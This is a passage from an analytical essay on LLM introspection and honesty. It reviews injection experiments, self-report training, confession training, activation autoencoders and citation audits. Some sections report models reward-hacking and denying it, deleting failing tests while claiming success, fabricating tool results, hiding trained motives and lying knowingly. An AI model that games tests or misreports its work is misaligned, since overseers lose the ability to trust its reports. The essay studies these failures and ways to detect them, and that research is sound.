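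This is a good reason not to take "I detect an injected thought" literally. But the models could have recognized the sushi trials from the prompt, without introspection, so their failure may show that they were bad at the whole task rather than unable to detect their own states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence. When they falsely told Qwen that they had retrained its weights, it detected injections about as well as when they described the method correctly. It seemed to detect a disturbance without identifying what kind it was.

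Tests without any injection have had mixed results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they gave to the text. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to write a sentence and judge the sampling temperature used to generate it, then compared their judgements with those of other models that saw only the text. Singh and colleagues cite this work as evidence that apparent introspection can fail such a comparison.

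The best-controlled positive result they describe comes from Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between things like flats on behalf of 100 invented people, using random weights on features such as price and size. The training examples never stated the weights. When asked in a new conversation how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. Versions without the training could not estimate the weights. The trained models reported their reasons more accurately than the students who judged the job applicant. But training may have stored a description of the models' preferences along with the preferences themselves. If so, the models were recalling facts about themselves, not observing their decisions.

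### Whether injections just make models unsure

*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post with experiments on 14 open models, offers a simpler explanation. It proposes that an injection makes a model less certain about everything, so a model that normally gives a confident "no" says "yes" more often to any question. Once the model has claimed to detect a thought, it then names the concept correctly because the injection is still making that name more likely. The post calls this concept leakage.

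Lindsey had checked that injections didn't make models answer "yes" to unrelated questions, but counting answers can miss a real shift. If $d$ is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and these are the only options, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose an injection raises $d$ by 3. If $d$ starts at −10 when a model is asked whether the Earth is flat, the probability that it says "yes" rises from about 0.005% to 0.09%, which nobody would notice. If $d$ starts at −2 when the model is asked about injected thoughts, the same shift raises the probability from 12% to 73%.

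The post therefore compares the scores directly. On average, injections moved models towards "yes" no more on the question about thoughts than on factual questions, but the difference varied widely between models. It was 4.14 in favour of the thought question for one small Qwen model and 2.83 against it for a larger one. In a more convincing test, the researcher injected either oceans or an unrelated concept, such as masquerades, and asked whether the model detected a thought about oceans. No model said "yes" significantly more readily when the injected concept matched the question. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* similarly proposes naming a concept the researchers hadn't injected and seeing whether the model still says "yes".

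Uncertainty can't explain all the results, however. A model that only loses confidence in "no" should report an injection at most half the time, but Gemma detected 63.8% of injections after Macar and colleagues removed the pattern behind refusals. Leakage can't explain the results from *Latent Introspection* either, because, as a commenter on *Introspection or entropy?* points out, that experiment switched the injection off before the model answered.

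Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) also tested for leakage in *Did I See It or Think It?*, using six models that process both images and text. When they injected a concept into Gemma 3 27B and asked for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept 3.3% of the time. When they used the same injection but asked about injected thoughts, it detected the injection and named the concept 31.3% of the time. If the injection had only been making the word more likely, the question should have mattered less. But only Gemma did better when asked about injected thoughts. Qwen3.5-35B named the concept more often when the question didn't mention them.

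In December 2026 the philosopher Derek Shiller reviewed a year of this research in *LLM Introspection* and repeated several of the experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The models most likely to be able to introspect belong to companies that don't let outsiders inspect their activations, so Shiller thinks it is up to researchers with that access to show that their models are different. That seems fair, since the strongest evidence from a leading model still comes from Anthropic's own 2025 tests of two Claude models that it has since replaced.

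A better experiment would combine the controls that these studies have used separately. Researchers would inject a concept while the model read one of five sentences, switch the injection off, and ask what the concept was and which sentence the model had been reading when it was injected. A tendency to say "yes" wouldn't help with either question. In other trials, the text alone would draw attention to a concept, and a nearly identical model would guess the answers from the transcript. Success would establish privileged access but not second-order computation. To test for that, Singh and colleagues suggest looking inside the model. If a feature represents "someone altered my state", it should respond to interventions that leave the activations at their normal size, and not to large activations that arise naturally. The model should also use the feature for other purposes, such as deciding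 when to hedge.

### An injected thought and an invented fact

Even a model that passed all these tests might not detect when it was inventing a reference. An injected concept is detectable because it doesn't fit the context. A question about a researcher's experiment has nothing to do with bread, so injecting the concept of bread makes the activations differ from those the text would normally produce. An invented reference fits the text very well, which is why the model produces it. GPT-4.1 also adds page numbers to references for real papers, so when it added them to the marketing paper, a detector of unusual activity might have found nothing.

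The check in the prefill experiment wouldn't help either. It seems to compare a word with what the model was about to output, and GPT-4.1 was about to output "P. Chitturi". Similarly, HW meant to say that he had been married for four months. Asking either one "Did you mean to say that?" would get a truthful "yes".

Experiments with images show that a model can easily mistake an injected concept for something it sees. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma a plain grey picture, injected a concept, and asked separately what it saw and what thought it detected. At the injection strength that worked best, it said it could see the injected object in 22.7% of trials, and at twice that strength in 51%. When the picture showed some other object, its rate of correct reports about the injected thought fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. With a slightly different prompt and no injection, the model still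 claimed to detect an injected thought for 93% of the pictures, and offered associations such as "temptation" for an apple. When asked for ordinary captions of photographs, it included injected objects that weren't there in up to 87% of them. These are failures of reality monitoring, and they are closer to fabrication than Lindsey's successes, because the model describes something it was never shown as though it had seen it.

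To report that it invented a fact, a model would have to register how it arrived at the fact, or at least how stable or familiar it was. Some models do carry signals of instability and unfamiliarity, but using them needn't involve introspection. Lindsey notes that the circuit for recognizing familiar names seems to work separately from the one that retrieves facts about them. A model could therefore say "I don't know this person" without checking whether it had retrieved any facts. There is some evidence that the two lines of research are connected. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report signals that arise in their own processing, and found that the models used some of the same components that detect injections. But the researchers chose low-level signals that they could check, and the models needed special training to report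 them.

A direct test would ask a model who wrote various famous and obscure papers, then ask after each answer whether it had recalled the names or made them up. Researchers would strengthen or weaken the internal signal of instability or unfamiliarity without changing the text, and see whether the model's reports changed too. A nearly identical model would read the same conversation and guess which answers were invented. If the first model's reports followed the signal and were more accurate than the second model's guesses, "I may have made this up" would give users information they couldn't get from the transcript. If not, the model would only be applying general knowledge about which references language models tend to invent.

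## Whether training or outside records can make reports honest

A company can train its model to admit when it has invented a reference. The training might make the model's warnings depend on how it produced each answer, or it might only make the model sound more candid. More accurate warnings would not by themselves show which had happened. Someone who guesses the temperature from the date will often be nearly right, and can improve with practice without ever looking at a thermometer. But she will be wrong on an unseasonably warm day, when people most need the report.

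Developers can also avoid relying on the model's own account by having a second program read its activations or by keeping outside records of where its claims came from.

### Training models to describe their decisions

To train a model to describe itself, researchers need to know the right description. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by choosing the preferences themselves, in the experiment with invented people who were choosing flats. Each person picked the option with the higher total

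$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i a_i$$

where $w_i$ is the random weight given to a feature such as ceiling height and $a_i$ is the option's score on it. The researchers worked out from GPT-4o's later choices which weights it had really learned.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the correct weights for half of the people and asked about the other half. The correlation between reported and real weights rose from about 0.5 to 0.74. For preferences that nobody had trained into the model, such as which cereal it would pick for Jean Valjean, the correlation also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71. The best figure for human participants in comparable studies is about 0.80.

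The improvement on untrained preferences is impressive, but it may have a simpler explanation than introspection, which Plunkett and colleagues didn't test for. GPT-4o may already have had general views about what matters in a cereal, and the training may have taught it to express them on the right scale. But learning to make decisions doesn't seem to be enough for a model to report them accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), faithful self-reports appeared rather suddenly, long after models had learned to make the decisions.

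Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got their ground truth by experimenting on the model itself. In one task, they ran Qwen3 8B on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from a sentence about Rome, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. In another, they recorded how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question affected Qwen's answer. They trained a copy of Qwen to predict these results for the original, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data for comparison. The table shows how often each model predicted the result exactly.

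| Model predicting Qwen3 8B | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues see Qwen's lead over Llama as a sign of privileged access. In the hint task, however, a copy of Qwen could work out what Qwen would answer without the hint, since the two have the same knowledge. It wouldn't need information about how the hint had affected the answer. A third task was to describe what activates a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B. The older Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, while a much larger Llama generally did worse. Having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model.

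The advantage disappeared in a study of more varied behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search ordinary chatbot conversations for odd replies and edit the prompts to look for the causes. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave the wrong range for a small random-number program in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Models trained on such results became much better at predicting which edits would change their own behaviour, even in kinds of conversation that the training hadn't covered. But Qwen3 8B, when trained on data about Llama 3.1 8B, predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama itself did, and Llama did equally well at predicting Qwen's when trained on data about Qwen.

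Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. On new cases, these explanations helped weak AI readers predict the model's behaviour, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong and misled strong readers. One would expect roughly the same result from training Gazzaniga's interpreter to speak better without reconnecting it to the other hemisphere.

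Researchers can directly test whether a report of a simple internal state depends on that state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* trained small models to report a single number, such as how active one artificial neuron was at a particular word. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text. The researchers then changed the neuron's value while the model was running. A model that was reading the neuron should have reported the new value, but for neurons in later layers the reports were mostly no better than chance. Like the woman with the calendar, the models had learned to estimate the usual value from other clues.

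The remedy was to include substituted values in the training. Leaving out a term that keeps the model's other behaviour stable, the training minimized

$$w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{substituted}}$$

where the two losses measure the errors in reporting the neuron's own values and the substituted ones, and $w$ sets the balance between them. The reports then followed substituted values much better, and they were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. The skill carried over to other positions in the text but not to neurons or layers that the training had left out.

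Training can make a report depend on the state it describes, but a high accuracy score doesn't show that the training has done this. To use the same method to teach a model to say "I made this up", researchers would have to know which internal state to alter. The signals of instability and unfamiliarity are the obvious candidates, but a model trained on them would still miss false answers that it gives consistently.

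### Confessions

In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 to follow its main answer with a confession, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and says whether it followed them. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reward for honesty is separate from the reward for the task, so a model that has cheated loses nothing by admitting it. Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in an average of 4.4% of cases.

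Suppose a model deletes a failing test from a program and tells the user that all the tests passed. The deletion is in its context, so it has the information it needs to confess accurately. GPT-4.1's context held no such evidence that its marketing reference was invented. If nothing else in the model marked the reference as invented either, the model could honestly report that it had supplied the reference as requested. A grader with a library catalogue could penalize that confession, but that would train the model to predict which of its references are wrong, much as Yax and colleagues' models learned to predict their own accuracy. The model might also learn to confess to every reference, which would be as unhelpful as the blanket warning.

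Dietz and colleagues faced the same limit when choosing training examples for a similar method. They added a small set of extra weights to a model, switched them on only after it had answered, and trained this "honest persona" to review the answer. They kept only examples in which the model had misbehaved and, as far as they could tell, was aware of it. They reasoned that training on faults the model hadn't noticed would teach it to report whatever happened to accompany those faults.

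They tested the method on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks of a grading system, such as higher scores for putting country populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. The honest persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the others. An ordinary Llama model that had never learned about the quirks flagged 46.1% of the exploiting answers and 1.7% of the others.

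The persona clearly drew on something the ordinary model lacked, but that may have been knowledge of the quirks rather than of how the answer was produced. In another version, the extra weights stayed off while the model read the answer, so the persona worked from the original activations. Dietz and colleagues expected this to make reports more accurate, but overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%. The persona may have worked much like a person who knows that he tends to exaggerate and can find the exaggerations in an old letter without remembering how he wrote it.

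### Reading activations from outside

Confessions depend on the model's cooperation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not, because it translates the model's activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two further copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation $h$ and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Its attempt is $\hat{h}$, and training reduces the error

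$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$$

Nobody has to know in advance what an activation means. To make the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The finished systems for three Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

The descriptions can be useful. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the sum before using the calculator, and a separate analysis of its circuits supported this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a contest in which AI auditors looked for a motive that researchers had secretly trained into a model. They found it 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without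 one.

The NLA descriptions also contain many invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had been reading. When a text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart, one description correctly said that the text concerned someone's real name, but gave three different wrong names. An unsupported claim may still be right about the activation, since a model may represent things that the text doesn't mention. But the wrong names for Hart look much like the invented co-authors in Niimi's references.

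Even so, an AI judge that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can evidently identify an activation very well while getting most of its details wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this follows from the training. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part explains what the activation does, but a false explanation would score just as well if it didn't move the reconstruction further from the original. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) draws a similar distinction between claims that matter to the reconstructor and claims that matter to the model.

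Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some evidence that the descriptions capture causes. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then chose another word about half the time, usually "mouse" or "house". Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits work, but reply that this shows only that the word identifies a state that affects the output. Researchers would have to test any further claim about what the state does by changing the state and watching the model. Šekrst and Geld suggest doing this routinely and labelling untested explanations as hypotheses. Their advice is sensible, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already recommend checking the descriptions by other methods, but it is hardest to follow where the tool would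 be most valuable, for instance when a model hides a goal that nobody knows about.

The verbalizer is in much the same position as P.S.'s left hemisphere. It receives one result of a process, has learned a lot about what usually produces such results, and writes something plausible. Karvonen and colleagues found that NLAs and two other activation readers didn't help an AI agent predict which prompt edits would alter a model's behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the input text already revealed.

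In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on fabrication. They gave Qwen3 8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", as if the activations encoded that the records weren't real. The results varied too much between training runs to be used to compare different NLAs. The model also had evidence that the tool had failed, so this is closer to the deleted test than to the marketing reference, which involved no failed search.

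Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by rewarding the verbalizer for statements that another model could verify. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, so they did it only briefly at the end. The reward covers claims about the text, because those are the ones the other model can check. It does not directly reward accurate claims about what the model being described was doing.

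### Diaries, citations and logs

A patient with severe amnesia can say what he did on Tuesday if he wrote it in a diary, without remembering Tuesday or even knowing whether he remembers it. In the choice blindness experiments, as Šekrst and Geld point out, Johansson and Hall could tell that people were defending the wrong photograph only because they had recorded the original choice.

Chatbots can have several kinds of outside record. With retrieval, software searches documents or the web and puts relevant passages in the model's context, so the model can copy and cite them. A log records every search and calculation and its result. A simple program can check whether a quotation appears in the cited document. None of these methods requires the model to know anything about itself. The log of the rigged calculator shows that it returned 492, regardless of what Opus 4.6 said afterwards. In Bazzani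 and Mossing's tasks, a log of the failed tool would expose the made-up results without anyone having to read the model's activations.

A record helps only if someone consults it and believes it. HW's medical file gave the correct length of his marriage, but it didn't change his mind. Opus 4.6 had the calculator's result in its context but gave its own answer. The model was right to reject that result, which was wrong, but a model that overrides its sources can also do so when they are correct.

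Citations are the records that users see most often, and audits have found many that don't support the claims attached to them. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check answers from four AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The engines with less accurate citations tended to get higher ratings for usefulness. In 2025 Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues found that about 30% of GPT-4o's statements on medical questions lacked support in the sources it cited, even with web search. Later that year, a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found serious sourcing problems in 31% of AI assistants' answers about the news. These studies measured different things, so they don't show a trend, and companies have since replaced the systems tested.

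A citation can also support a claim that the model didn't get from the cited document. Jonas Wallat and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model may write something from its weights and then attach a document that happens to agree. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were to documents the model hadn't actually based its answer on. Such a citation still backs the claim, but it is a poor guide to how the model will behave when the documents disagree with what it learned in training.

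Records don't cover everything a user might ask about. If the model answers from its weights, the log shows only that it looked nothing up, which is true of both the Swin Transformer reference and the invented one. If it combines five documents into a conclusion that none of them states, there is no passage to check the conclusion against. A log can show that a model rejected a loan application after reading the applicant's postcode, but not whether the postcode was the reason. Outside records can also be wrong. Some published papers now contain invented references, so a search may turn up a document that cites a paper nobody wrote.

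### Which account of honesty each remedy serves

On the belief-based account, confessions help the most, because they reward a model for saying what it believes about its own conduct. Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote that the moon landing was faked after identifying the claim as false. A confession could have corrected that statement, although the statement would still have been a lie. The MASK benchmark relies only on a model's answers for evidence of what it believes. An activation reader might one day give researchers evidence from another source, but its output currently contains too many fabrications to settle a disputed case. If GPT-4.1 had no belief about the marketing reference, then confessions, activation readers and library catalogues can't reveal one.

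The catalogue does much better when reports are judged by whether they are true. A program that looked up all of Niimi's hundred references before a user saw them could catch every one that matches no paper. The imagined third chatbot's selective warnings missed some of these. If the catalogue's entries were complete, the program could also catch references with wrong details. Catalogues have gaps, so the program should label a missing reference "not found" rather than "invented". A confession, by contrast, leaves the false reference in place and adds a true statement about it.

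If honesty means giving people good reasons for trust, it matters who receives the report. Users never see the reviews in Dietz and colleagues' system, so the reviews may give a developer reason to trust the model but give users none. Users do see citations, which encourage trust whether or not it is deserved. A company that knows a quarter of its citations don't support their claims is in Suze's position, and should check them or warn people who are about to rely on them.

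Software could also use the log to mark which statements are based on a retrieved passage and which came from the model alone. That would be a more useful warning than "I can't tell", because it varies by statement and doesn't depend on introspection. It wouldn't show which unsourced statements are wrong, so the user would still depend on whatever the model can detect about its own answers.
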